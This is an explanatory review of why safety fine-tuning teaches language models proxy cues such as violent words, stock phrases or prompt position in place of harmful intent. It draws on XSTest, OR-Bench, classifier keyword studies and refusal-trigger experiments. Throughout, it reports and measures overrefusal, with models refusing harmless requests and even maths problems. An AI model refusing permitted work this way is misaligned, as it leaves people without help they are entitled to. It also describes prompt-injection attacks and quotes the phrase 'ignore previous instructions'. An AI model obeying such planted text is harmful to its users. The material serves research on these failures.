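# Which of two co-occurring features a language model learns from safety fine-tuning

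## What does safety training leave open when two features always appear together?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Safety fine-tuning is the part of this further training that makes the model refuse harmful requests or handle them in another way the developer intends.

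Developers teach models to refuse harmful requests mostly through examples, and every example has properties besides the one it is meant to illustrate. A request for help with a murder has a harmful aim, and it usually also contains a word like "kill". If all the harmful requests in the training data contain violent words and none of the harmless ones do, a model that refuses because of the words fits the data just as well as one that refuses because of the aim. Researchers call such properties features. Here, harmful intent is the intended feature, which the developer wants the model to act on. Violent wording is a proxy feature, which accompanies the intended feature in training but should not decide the model's behaviour.

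Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the later training of language models into three methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict the response paired with each prompt (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). For safety, developers pair harmful requests with refusals (*Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, 2026). Preference training uses two responses to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and one as rejected, and shifts the model towards the chosen one. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes using such pairs to teach a model which categories of request warrant a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Lambert discusses this method mainly for tasks whose answers a program can check. For safety, OpenAI uses other models as graders. In *From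 Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) multiply a safety score by a helpfulness score.

### A grid with two empty cells

Violent wording and harmful intent can each be present or absent, which gives four kinds of request. Two of the four have only one of these features. "How do I kill a Python process?" is violently worded but harmless, because "kill" is the ordinary term for stopping a running program, in this case one written in the language Python. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a set of test prompts for language models, contrasts "kill a Python process" with "kill a person". A request can also be harmful but mildly worded, such as a courteous question about getting hold of an elderly relative's savings without the relative noticing.

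| | Harmless intent | Harmful intent |
|---|---|---|
| **Mild wording** | "How do I bake bread?" Correct response: answer. Present in training. | A courteous request for help in taking a relative's savings. Correct response: refuse. Absent from training. |
| **Violent wording** | "How do I kill a Python process?" Correct response: answer. Absent from training. | A request for help in killing a person. Correct response: refuse. Present in training. |

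Suppose the developer's training data include only requests where the two features match, so that violent words appear exactly when the intent is harmful. The training loss, which is the number that training reduces, then cannot distinguish a rule about words from a rule about intent. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the example response. Treat each response as a choice between refusing and answering, and compare two models. The first refuses with probability 0.99 if the request contains violent words and 0.01 if it does not. The second refuses with probability 0.99 if the request is harmful and 0.01 if it is harmless. Both models refuse a request for help killing a person with probability 0.99, and both answer a question about bread with probability 0.99. Each model has a loss of −ln 0.99, about 0.01, on every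 training example, and adding more data of the same kind would not create a difference. Preference training and reinforcement learning have the same problem, because both models rank the chosen response above the rejected one on every training prompt and both receive the same reward.

Four rules fit these data, because a model could either refuse or answer in each of the two cells with no examples. Besides following the word rule or the intent rule, it could refuse whenever either feature is present, or only when both are.

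Requests in the empty cells are conflict cases, where the intended feature and the proxy feature call for different behaviour. A model that follows the word rule gets all of them wrong. It refuses the harmless Python question, which is overrefusal, and helps with the theft of the savings, which is missed harm. The "either" rule leads to overrefusal but no missed harm, and the "both" rule leads to missed harm but no overrefusal. A researcher who measures only overrefusal therefore cannot tell the word rule from the "either" rule.

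Both errors occur in deployed models. Röttger and colleagues attributed the false refusals they found in 2023 to "lexical overfitting", excessive sensitivity to certain words or phrases. Yuan and colleagues report that refusal training works against openly malicious prompts but can miss harm when users hide their aim inside an innocent-looking request. These misses are weaker evidence that the model learned a rule based on words, because a well-hidden aim may leave no trace in the text for any rule to use.

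A counterexample is a conflict case that the developer adds to the training data with the correct response, and it gives the word rule and the intent rule different losses. If the data contain the Python question with a proper answer, the word-rule model gives that answer a probability of only 0.01 and has a loss of −ln 0.01, about 4.6, while the intent-rule model's loss is still 0.01. The average loss differs little when counterexamples are scarce. At one per thousand training examples, the word rule's average loss exceeds the intent rule's by less than 0.005. Which empty cell the developer fills also matters. Harmless requests with violent words raise the loss of the word rule and the "either" rule but not of the "both" rule, and a model that follows the "both" rule will still help with harmful requests phrased in mild words.

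### Why an ordinary test set reveals neither error

Developers commonly split their data at random, train on one part and test on the other. The test part then comes from the same two cells as the training part, so all four rules score 100%. Even if one test prompt in a hundred is a conflict case, the word rule still scores 99%.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network on a toy problem, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared in other positions, because it had learned location instead of shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training pictures,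 since the moons were smaller, and nothing in those pictures marked shape as the right feature to use.

So the test has to deliberately include both kinds of conflict cases. XSTest has 250 safe prompts that use similar vocabulary to unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Röttger and colleagues added the unsafe prompts because a model that complies with everything would get a perfect score on the safe prompts alone.

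Even a mixed test can mislead if its safe and unsafe prompts differ in other ways, for example if the malicious ones are also more technical. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 115 sets of prompts in which the task stays the same and the intent varies between benign, malicious and "dual-use", meaning that the request could serve either purpose. A set counts as safe only if the model responds safely to all three versions. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had about the same average safety, but GPT-5.4 had more safe sets. These scores do not by themselves identify the feature that a model follows, because a model may recognise the risk in a request and still give away too much detail.

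### Shortcuts in image and text classifiers

The problem is older than safety fine-tuning. Geirhos and colleagues use the word "shortcut" for a decision rule that performs well on standard tests but fails under harder conditions. Their best-known example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), in which image classifiers recognised cows on alpine pastures but missed or misjudged them on beaches. Cows in photographs mostly stand on grass, so a classifier can often use grass to identify them.

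Text classifiers can also learn a feature that merely accompanies the intended one. In natural language inference, a system has to decide whether one sentence follows from another. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) trained a simple classifier on the second sentence alone, and it still did well because the people who wrote those sentences had habits of wording that gave away the label.

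In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) then tested specific shortcuts in the same task. One was to assume that the first sentence implies the second whenever it contains all the second sentence's words. This shortcut fails for "The actor was paid by the judge", which does not imply "The actor paid the judge". In the training set they examined, 2,158 examples supported the shortcut and 261 contradicted it. All four models they trained scored well on the ordinary test set. On cases where this shortcut or one of two related ones gave the wrong answer, accuracy was mostly below 10%, compared with 50% for guessing.

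This result is more worrying than the one with the stars and moons, because 261 training examples had one feature without the other and the models still followed the proxy. McCoy and colleagues point out that 133 of these counterexamples had a negation in the first sentence only. A model could handle those by learning a small rule about negation and keep the word-overlap rule for everything else. Adding training examples of the kind the models had got wrong made the failures less severe.

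In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. They trained models repeatedly, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that fixes the starting values and the order of the data. Ordinary test scores stayed the same, but results on "stress tests", which probe one chosen aspect of behaviour, varied from run to run. They distinguish this from cases where using the proxy improves the score. For example, surgeons' ink marks around suspicious skin lesions reflect a doctor's judgement. If that judgement can't be recovered from the rest of the picture, the best predictor on such data has to use the ink. When two features always appear together, leaving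 two cells of the grid empty, training is underspecified in the strict sense. Real safety data probably lie between the two situations, with a few counterexamples and many proxies of varying quality.

### Why refusal is harder to pin down than a cow

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which traces several misplaced behaviours of the open model Tülu 3 to its training data, argues that such data show that a behaviour like refusal should occur but rarely specify exactly when. For example, a thousand refused requests for weapons leave open how the model should respond to a novelist's question about a stabbing. In image classification, by contrast, a photograph of a cow on a beach has an agreed label, and anyone who suspects that a model has learned a shortcut can collect more such photographs.

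Two people can type the same request with different aims, so a model can at best act on the evidence of intent in the text and its context. Yuan and colleagues call intent "relatively subjective" and give the example "exploit this buffer overflow", a request about a common software flaw that could come from an attacker or from someone testing their own system. Their automatic intent classifier tended towards caution and labelled some arguably dual-use prompts as malicious. Uppaal and colleagues had the same difficulty when constructing their prompts. The model that wrote them often made the dual-use versions too malicious or too benign, and a second model had to send those back.

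The boundary also moves when the developer changes its policy, so the same request can shift from one column of the grid to the other. OpenAI's older rule on illicit behaviour required models to refuse anything that sought or closely resembled advice for wrongdoing. Under the newer rule, as Yuan and colleagues describe it, the test is whether a response would materially lower the barrier to harm, and a broad overview of how car thieves work is now acceptable.

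### What could tip the choice

When the training loss is the same, or nearly the same, whichever feature the model uses, the outcome depends on how the model learns. Three properties of the features might predict it. Salience is how readily the model can pick up a feature from its input or from its internal activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to an output. Frequency covers how often the features occur in the training data and how often one occurs without the other. Description length is the number of bits needed to state a rule, and it can also include the bits needed to encode the data under that rule. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, argue that more data moves a learner from a simple shortcut to a complex feature only once the complex feature saves more bits in encoding the data than its longer rule adds.

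Violent wording seems to be more salient than harmful intent and to have a shorter description length. The words appear in the request itself, and a short list of them makes a usable rule, whereas intent depends on what the verb applies to and often on things left unsaid. But a language model is trained on a lot of text about crime before safety fine-tuning, so it may already have a compact representation of harmful intent, and the intent rule could then be short too.

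The three properties also overlap. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two features of a string of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether four other inputs had an odd sum. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in the activations just before the output. Training the hard feature first narrowed this gap but did not close it. In other experiments, how common a feature was in the data also changed how strongly the networks represented it. *Representation biases* (2025), a follow-up, points to similar patterns in larger models trained on more natural data. An experimenter who makes the word "kill" more common in the training data may therefore also make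 it more salient, and could easily attribute the result to the wrong property.

Lampinen and colleagues gave each feature its own output, so the features never competed to determine a single response. *Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* sets up that competition in an experiment with 37 text features. It trains classifiers on two matching cells of a grid like the one above and tests them on the other two.

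## Do safety-tuned models refuse because of words and topics?

Outside researchers rarely control the training data of widely used models, so they usually can't set two features against each other in training. They can still change the request and see whether the refusal changes.

Researchers learn more about why a model refuses a request when they change less of it. Suppose a model refuses "How do I kill a Python process?" It is probably reacting to the word "kill", but it might refuse most questions about computer commands. Asking how to stop a Python process would separate the two explanations, because only the word changes. Overrefusal tests mostly leave this step out, since researchers built them to count false refusals rather than to explain them.

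### How XSTest and OR-Bench find requests that models wrongly refuse

Röttger and colleagues wrote the safe prompts of XSTest by hand, 25 for each of ten ways in which a harmless request can resemble a harmful one. Some prompts use a word in its harmless sense, such as "coke" for the drink. Others name a harmless target (gutting a fish), set a violent act in a video game, or ask for a fictional character's private details. They made the unsafe prompts by editing the safe ones as little as possible, often changing only the target of the verb. They read the responses themselves and marked each as a full refusal, a partial refusal or an answer.

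Meta's Llama 2 refused safe prompts most often. With its original system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), it fully refused 38% of them and partly refused another 22%. GPT-4 fully refused 6%. A small model from Mistral refused almost no safe prompts, but it also fully complied with 64% of the unsafe ones.

Two details of the Llama 2 results are hard to explain as a simple reaction to words. Full refusals fell to 14% when Röttger and colleagues removed the system prompt but kept the same model and requests. Llama 2 also refused prompts about violent acts in a harmless setting more often than any other type (24 of 25), even though it mostly recognised the setting. Asked how to kill someone in the game *Call of Duty*, it declined to explain killing "whether in a video game or in real life". That answer reads more like an overly broad rule about violence than a misunderstood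 word, though the reason a model gives need not be the cause of its refusal. Röttger and colleagues suspect that words like "killing" occurred mostly in unsafe requests in Llama 2's safety data. Meta has not published those data, so they could not check.

If a model answers the question about killing a Python process but refuses to help kill a person, it must be using something besides the word "kill" to decide. If it refuses both, the word may be the reason, but we can't confirm that from this pair because XSTest has no matching prompt that makes the same request in milder language.

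Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, automated the writing of such prompts. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few safety restrictions, first wrote 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories, such as violence, privacy and self-harm. It then rewrote each one as five harmless prompts that a cautious model might still refuse. Three other models voted on whether each rewrite was safe, and 80,000 passed. Measured against expert labels, the three models let through 16% of harmful prompts. Harmful rewrites were rare to begin with, so Cui and colleagues estimate that only about 2% of the prompts that passed are harmful.

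Researchers mostly use a subset of about 1,000 hard prompts. Cui and colleagues chose prompts for it that at least three large or recent models had already refused, so high refusal rates on this subset are partly a result of the selection. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 refused 99.8% of the prompts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 44%. The rate fell from 96% for the largest Llama 2 model to 3% for a Llama 3.1 model of the same size, but rose from 10% for Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro to 88% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

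Across the 32 models that Cui and colleagues tested, those that refused more harmful prompts also refused more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. This doesn't show what the models react to, because a model that is more cautious overall refuses more of everything, whether it reacts to words or to intent. Rewriting harmful prompts into harmless ones also changes many things at once. One OR-Bench prompt, about "legitimate ways to protect my assets from being discovered", contains no violent word, and a refusal could come from the topic, the phrase "being discovered", or a reasonable doubt about the user's aim.

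### How often leading models refuse harmless requests now

Strong models now rarely refuse XSTest's safe prompts. Cui and colleagues noted in 2024 that Llama 3 70B answered nearly all of them. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, refused 0.23% of benign requests, compared with 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.13% for Opus 4.1. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a review of Anthropic's published test results, adds that the false refusals clustered around chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking.

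The system cards of 2026, in which developers describe their tests of new models, also mostly report low rates of over-refusal. In June, Anthropic reported "very low rates of over-refusal" for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic claims one of the lowest rates of any recent model. Sonnet 5 is an exception. Anthropic found that it refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 on cybersecurity-related tasks in the coding tool Claude Code, but also refused more harmless ones.

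The fall from 38% on XSTest to well under 1% overstates the improvement, because the figures come from different test sets and different developers, and XSTest uses prompts designed to cause false refusals. Still, a model that refused "How do I kill a Python process?" would now be unusual.

In sensitive fields, some over-refusal now comes from classifiers outside the model. Anthropic uses them to screen requests to its strongest models, and requests that Fable 5's classifiers block go to the older Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on about 8% of the tasks in one independent evaluator's index, mostly science questions. A second evaluator, Vals AI, saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026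 to reduce false positives, but still bars dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic reduced false positives further with Fable 5.1, but accepts that its classifiers will still block some benign uses "out of an abundance of caution".

Blocks like these can be wrong for the user even when the classifier has learned what the developer intended. If a developer decides to bar all of virology, the topic is the intended feature. The classifier has learned a proxy only if the developer meant to bar dangerous virology and the classifier reacts to the word "virus" instead.

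### Keywords in safety classifiers

Some openly available classifiers do react to words. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, looked for words in the classifiers' training data that go with one label. They scored each word *w* for each label *y* (safe or harmful) by local mutual information:

LMI(*w*, *y*) = *p*(*w*, *y*) · log( *p*(*y* | *w*) / *p*(*y*) )

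The first factor is how often the word and the label occur together. The second compares how common the label is among prompts with the word to how common it is among all prompts. A word therefore scores high if it is frequent and strongly associated with one label.

In the training data of WildGuard, a widely used classifier, the scores reflected grammar more than violence. The safe prompts were mostly questions and the harmful ones mostly commands, so "write", "create" and "generate" became signs of harm, a proxy that a search for violent words alone would have missed. Tasawong and colleagues illustrate the resulting error with a harmless request to create a social media campaign about obesity, which was labelled harmful.

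They then strung together between 1 and 100 words drawn at random from the 100 most associated with harm. WildGuard and another classifier, NemoGuard, generally flagged more of these strings as the number of words grew, and flagged far more of them than strings of random vocabulary. The strings have no intent, so the words alone were enough to trigger the classifiers. But users wouldn't type strings like these, and the test doesn't show how much the words count when a sentence has a clear meaning.

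WildGuard must be using more than the difference between questions and commands to identify unsafe prompts. All XSTest prompts, safe and unsafe, are questions, yet WildGuard flagged 91.5% of the unsafe ones, and 98.4% of the prompts it flagged were unsafe.

Tasawong and colleagues also tried to remove the keyword effect without retraining. They shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroys most of the meaning but keeps the keywords, and subtracted a share of the classifier's output on the shuffled version from its output on the original. When they applied the full correction for harm-associated words, precision, the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, rose from 69% to 75% on average over six test sets. Recall, the share of harmful prompts that the classifier catches, fell from 94% to 86%, because the keywords had helped it catch many of them.

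*The Illusion of Intent* (2026) tested probes for malicious requests on several language models. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations while the model stays unchanged. The probes' AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when telltale words were removed. Guessing would give 0.5, so the probes now ranked most pairs the wrong way round. Removing the words may itself have left a misleading pattern behind. Even without that problem, the result would show only what the probes rely on, and the models' own refusals could rely on something else.

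### Scoring 71,583 words by their pull towards refusal

In *Which Words a Model Fears* (November 2026), Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita measured how strongly individual words move a model towards refusal. They developed the method on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, and confirmed it on seven other models with up to 27 billion parameters.

The first step was to find what harmful words have in common inside the model. Zhang and colleagues took 96 prompts and 24 pairs of words, each with a harmful word and a neutral word of matching length, such as "bomb" and "garden". They added "bomb" to the end of a prompt, recorded the activations in a late layer just before the model's answer begins, did the same with "garden", and subtracted the second record from the first. The subtraction removes the effect of the prompt itself and of having a stray word at the end. For prompt *p* and word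 pair *w*, they split the difference *D* into four parts:

*D*(*p*, *w*) = *μ* + *A*(*p*) + *B*(*w*) + *I*(*p*, *w*)

Here *μ* is the average over all prompts and word pairs, *A* is what a prompt adds to it, *B* is what a word pair adds, and *I* is what remains for the particular combination. The average *μ* made up 30% of the total squared length, and the word-specific part *B* only 15%. Different harmful words therefore shift the activations in largely the same direction, given by *μ*.

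Activations can differ in ways that don't affect the answer, so Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the direction changes behaviour. Adding 1.5 times *μ* to the activations on unaltered prompts raised refusal by 4 to 39 percentage points, depending on the model. Subtracting the same amount on prompts with an added harmful word lowered refusal by 9 to 28 percentage points. Random directions of equal length changed refusal by at most 2 percentage points.

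They then added each of 71,583 words to 48 harmless OR-Bench prompts that Qwen3.5-4B refuses, and measured how far the activations moved along the direction. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes ranked highest. "Bomb" ranked higher than 97% of the words and "shoot" higher than 91%.

These ranks depend on the surrounding prompts. In a second scan, with 40 harmless prompts that the model almost never refuses, "bomb" fell to the 70th percentile and "shoot" to the 25th. The two rankings correlated at only 0.32, although each was stable when Zhang and colleagues split its prompts in half. A word matters more in a prompt that the model is already close to refusing.

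For each model, Zhang and colleagues next picked 40 words from across its ranking and added them to new prompts that the model refused about half the time. The refusal rate was 32 to 71 points higher with the top words than with the bottom ones. The rankings differed between models, but 60 words were in the top 1% for all eight.

Adding a word to a prompt can also change the prompt's meaning, so this still doesn't isolate the effect of the word itself. When the top ten words from the second scan were added to the end of harmless prompts, the refusal rate was 37 points higher than with neutral words, but in nearly 99% of the refusals the model treated the extra word as part of the request. A recipe request that ends with a term for a sexual crime is arguably a different request, and the model may be refusing because of its new apparent meaning.

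In the most informative check, Zhang and colleagues replaced a word already in the request. They replaced the highest-scoring word in harmless OR-Bench prompts with a synonym that had no harmful association. As a control, they replaced the word with the score nearest zero. Refusal fell by 5 to 29 points when they replaced the highest-scoring word and by 1 to 5 points in the control. On the safe XSTest prompts, which the models refuse less often, replacing the highest-scoring word lowered refusal by at most 13 points.

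This comparison depends on whether the synonyms preserve the meaning of the prompts. A language model wrote them, and a different model judged that only 33% of the key replacements still asked for the same thing, compared with more than 80% of the control replacements. A second, more lenient judge accepted 53% of the key replacements. In the pairs that the first judge accepted, the effect was smaller but still present, with refusal falling by 5 to 19 points, compared with 1 to 4 for the controls. No human has checked the pairs. With that reservation, this is good evidence that a single word can decide whether a model refuses a request whose meaning stays the same.

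The models evidently process "kill" in context rather than matching it against a list of forbidden words, though its presence can still change a close decision. In XSTest, "kill" is the strongest word in both safe and unsafe prompts, yet the prompts' positions along the direction separated the two groups almost perfectly, with an AUROC between 0.94 and 0.998.

Zhang and colleagues do not know whether this sensitivity comes from safety fine-tuning or from earlier training, because they tested only models that had finished training. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* looks for the source in the harmful requests used for fine-tuning.

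### Models trained to reject prompt attacks

*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares models before and after fine-tuning on a related problem. In a prompt attack, or prompt injection, someone plants an instruction in text that a model processes, such as a web page, so that the model follows it instead of doing its real task. Developers defend models by fine-tuning them on examples of such attacks. In these examples, the planted instruction often comes late in the prompt and uses stock phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". The paper tests whether two of these defences, StruQ and SecAlign, taught Llama 3 and Mistral models to react to position, typical words or topic.

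To test the effect of position, they put two unrelated, harmless exam questions into one prompt and recorded how often the model refused each. The table shows their results for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

| Model | First question refused | Second question refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no defence | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
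| Mistral, no defence | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

On a set of graduate-level science questions, the defended models refused the second question 34% to 74% of the time, while the undefended models refused it 8% to 16% of the time. The fine-tuning must have caused most of the difference, because both questions are harmless and of the same kind, and the undefended models answer nearly all of the second MMLU questions.

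The design doesn't show whether the models refuse the second question because it comes late or because it is an additional task, as a planted instruction would be. A model that had learned "do only the first task" would produce the same table, and that rule is reasonable for a system under attack. Li and colleagues also tried five questions in one prompt with Mistral and StruQ, and refusals rose steadily from one position to the next. A strict "first task only" rule would refuse questions two to five equally often, so lateness probably matters as well.

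Li and colleagues write in their abstract that one trigger token can raise false refusals by up to 50%, but their evidence on single words is weaker than this suggests. The number comes from LakeraGuard, a separate filter, which rejected 9% of ordinary safe prompts and 58.5% of 113 harmless prompts containing trigger words typical of attacks. Those two sets of prompts differ in more than the trigger words. When Li and colleagues deleted these words from the 113 prompts, LakeraGuard still rejected 47.7%, so the words account for about 11 of the 49 points. For another filter, ProtectAIv2, deleting them lowered rejections from 54% to 24%, which is strong evidence that it relies on words.

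Three of the four fine-tuned models falsely refused 5 to 12 percentage points more of the 113 prompts than their undefended versions did, while the fourth model's false refusals fell to zero. A difference of 5 points is six prompts. This comparison measures the effect of fine-tuning on prompts that contain trigger words, not the effect of the words themselves.

The evidence is weakest for topic. Li and colleagues set out to compare harmless prompts on topics from the defence data with harmless prompts on unfamiliar topics, but they report only accuracy on exam questions, all of which lie outside the defence data's subject matter. The abstract reports accuracy drops of up to 40%, while the largest drop in the reported averages is 18.8 points, for Llama 3 with StruQ. For five of the six models, these averages match those from the two-question prompts, apart from rounding, so the supposed topic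 effect is largely the position effect counted again. On MMLU, Llama 3 with StruQ fell from 68% to 60% on first questions and from 62% to 5% on second questions. Mistral lost about 15 points on first questions with either defence, so position doesn't explain all the damage from fine-tuning, but unfamiliar topics are only one possible cause of the rest.

Li and colleagues attribute the shortcuts partly to the defence data, which lack counterexamples, that is, harmless examples that look like attacks. They leave to future work whether adding such examples would preserve the models' resistance to real attacks.

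## How does harmless wording become a reason to refuse?

Most of the text in a harmful request is harmless. Suppose someone asks a model to help make a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as customers. The deception is harmful, but the request also includes ordinary wording about asking for help and making a product video. Safety fine-tuning pairs the whole request with a refusal, and nothing in the example shows that the deception is the reason for it. The model may therefore learn to refuse requests about promotional videos in general.

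The example comes from *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, in which Xue, Qi and colleagues call such leftover harmless wording a refusal trigger. A trigger can be an object, an action or a stock phrase such as "Can you help me", as well as an alarming word like "kill", if the model has learned to associate it with refusing.

### Removing the harm from a harmful request

Xue and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with answers. Their loss gives each kind of data its own weight:

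*L* = *α* · Σ *ℓ*(harmful request, refusal) + (1 − *α*) · Σ *ℓ*(harmless request, answer)

Here *ℓ* is the loss on a single example, and *α* lies between 0 and 1. At *α* = 1 the harmless data have no effect, and at *α* = 0.2 they have a weight of 0.8. One of the models was an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 8B, which answers most harmful requests. Another was the ordinary Llama 2 chat model, which already had safety training.

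They then used GPT-4o to remove the harm from the training requests. GPT-4o first extracted the harmless events from a request, then rewrote the request to keep those events and change only what was necessary. If GPT-4o declined to answer the rewritten request, they repeated the extraction. For example, a request for the steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for the steps to access the cabinet and retrieve the documents "legally and securely". Besides removing the crime, GPT-4o added that last phrase, which makes a refusal more clearly a mistake.

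GPT-4o also paraphrased each stripped request at three levels, from closest to loosest. Level 1 keeps every object and action and changes only the wording. Level 2 may drop one object or action, and Level 3 may drop any number. At Level 3, the example question no longer mentions the filing cabinet and becomes how to "safely obtain documents from an office environment". The table gives the share of these requests that the models refused. The Llama 2 training differed slightly because each example refusal began with a few words of compliance.

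| Request | Llama 3 before training | Llama 3, *α* = 0.2 | Llama 3, *α* = 1 | Llama 2 before training | Llama 2, *α* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripped request | 3.63% | 71.37% | 100% | 22.18% | 66.94% |
| Level 1 | 3.23% | 70.56% | 100% | 16.63% | 66.13% |
| Level 2 | 3.21% | 64.26% | 99.60% | 14.86% | 62.25% |
| Level 3 | 2.01% | 45.38% | 96.39% | 3.21% | 31.73% |

Fine-tuning caused the refusals, since Llama 3 had answered nearly all the same requests beforehand. The learned proxy seems closer to a topic or a combination of actions than to particular words. Refusals barely fell at Level 1, which changes the words but keeps the content, and fell much further at Level 3, where the content changes too. The *α* = 1 column is less informative, because a model trained only on refusals may end up refusing everything.

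The table doesn't include harmless requests unrelated to the triggers, but other results in the paper suggest that models refused those too. After fine-tuning with general harmless data, the same Llama 3 model refused 57% of the requests in Koala, a collection of ordinary user questions, and 96% of the grade-school maths problems in GSM8K. Resemblance to a trigger is very unlikely to explain the refusals of maths problems. Both refusal rates are higher than the 45% for Level 3, although the two runs may have used different settings.

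The refusal text may be part of the explanation. In tests on Llama 3 8B, *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) found that training on one fixed refusal was like training the model to give the same output whatever the input. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, also blame stock refusal sentences for false refusals. On this account, refusals rise for every kind of request, and rise further for requests that resemble a trigger.

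### Are refused requests close to the triggers inside the model?

Xue and colleagues also compared activations. They fine-tuned Llama 2 with *α* = 1 and gave it the Koala requests. They then measured the cosine similarity between the activations at the last token of each request (a token is a piece of text, often a word) and those for each trigger. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Xue and colleagues averaged it over the layers from the 15th onwards, and then over the 5, 10, 15 or 20 closest triggers. The requests the model refused were closer to the triggers than those it answered.

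Similar activations in late layers have been read as evidence that triggers act as "anchors" for refusal. But the fine-tuned model refuses about 95% of the triggers themselves, and late-layer activations reflect what a model is about to write, so two requests may look alike there only because the model is about to refuse both. If the activations come from the fine-tuned model, as the description suggests, the result is close to circular. Activations from before fine-tuning would be a better test, because the model still answers most of these requests at that stage.

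### Training on 248 stripped requests

If triggers cause overrefusal, teaching the model to answer them should reduce it. Xue and colleagues therefore used 248 stripped requests, each paired with an answer, as the harmless part of the training data. For comparison, they used about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. The results for Llama 3 were as follows.

| Test set | Before training | Alpaca as harmless data | Stripped requests as harmless data |
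|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmless requests refused* | | | |
| OR-Bench, hard set | 16.83% | 99.85% | 59.21% |
| JailbreakBench, harmless half | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| Koala | 5% | 57.22% | 21.11% |
| GSM8K (maths) | 0% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
| SQL-1K (database queries) | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| *Harmful requests answered* | | | |
| SorryBench | 85.71% | 1.36% | 7.95% |
| JailbreakBench, harmful half | 80% | 0% | 3% |
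| HEx-PHI | 84.55% | 0% | 2.12% |

The stripped requests did far better than Alpaca, a general set almost ninety times as large, but they led to a few more harmful answers. This difference was larger when the training used reinforcement learning, with Llama 3 answering 25% of the harmful SorryBench requests with the stripped data, compared with 8% with Alpaca.

The paper overstates the improvement in one place, claiming that the method brings refusals below their level before training. All five refusal rates in the table above are higher than before training. Across the four combinations of model and training method in the paper, refusals rose in 16 of 20 comparisons, stayed the same in two and fell in two. One of the falls was from 5% to 4.44%.

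The column the paper labels as an average is also wrong. For the stripped requests on Llama 3, it gives 32.90, which is the sum of the average refusal rate (28.54) and the average rate of harmful answers (4.36). Their mean is 16.45. A second table uses a different formula, so the same model before training scores 89.95 in one table and 70.72 in the other. With either formula, the stripped requests still score better than Alpaca in all four combinations.

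The refusal rates and harmful-answer rates both come from searching replies for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". A reply that apologises and then helps counts as a refusal, and a useless reply to a harmful request counts as a harmful answer if it contains no such phrase. These errors could shift individual figures by several percentage points, but they are unlikely to explain a fall from 96% to 1% on maths problems.

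It is unclear whether the match with the harmful requests made the difference, because the two sets of harmless data also differ in size, topic and perhaps who wrote the answers. Who wrote the answers can matter a great deal. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) kept almost the same 5,000 harmless prompts but replaced answers from an outside source with the trained model's own, after checking them with a classifier. Refusals of XSTest's safe prompts fell from 15.2% to 5.2%.

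The best evidence for matching comes from a smaller test, in which Xue and colleagues trained on the paraphrases instead of the stripped requests. Refusals on Koala rose from 21% to 55% with Level 2 and to 60% with Level 3, about the same as with Alpaca. The paraphrases come from the same harmful requests and the same writer, GPT-4o, so neither can explain the increase. The model also answered fewer harmful SorryBench requests, 3% to 4% instead of 8%. The test covered one model and two test sets, but the effect on Koala is large.

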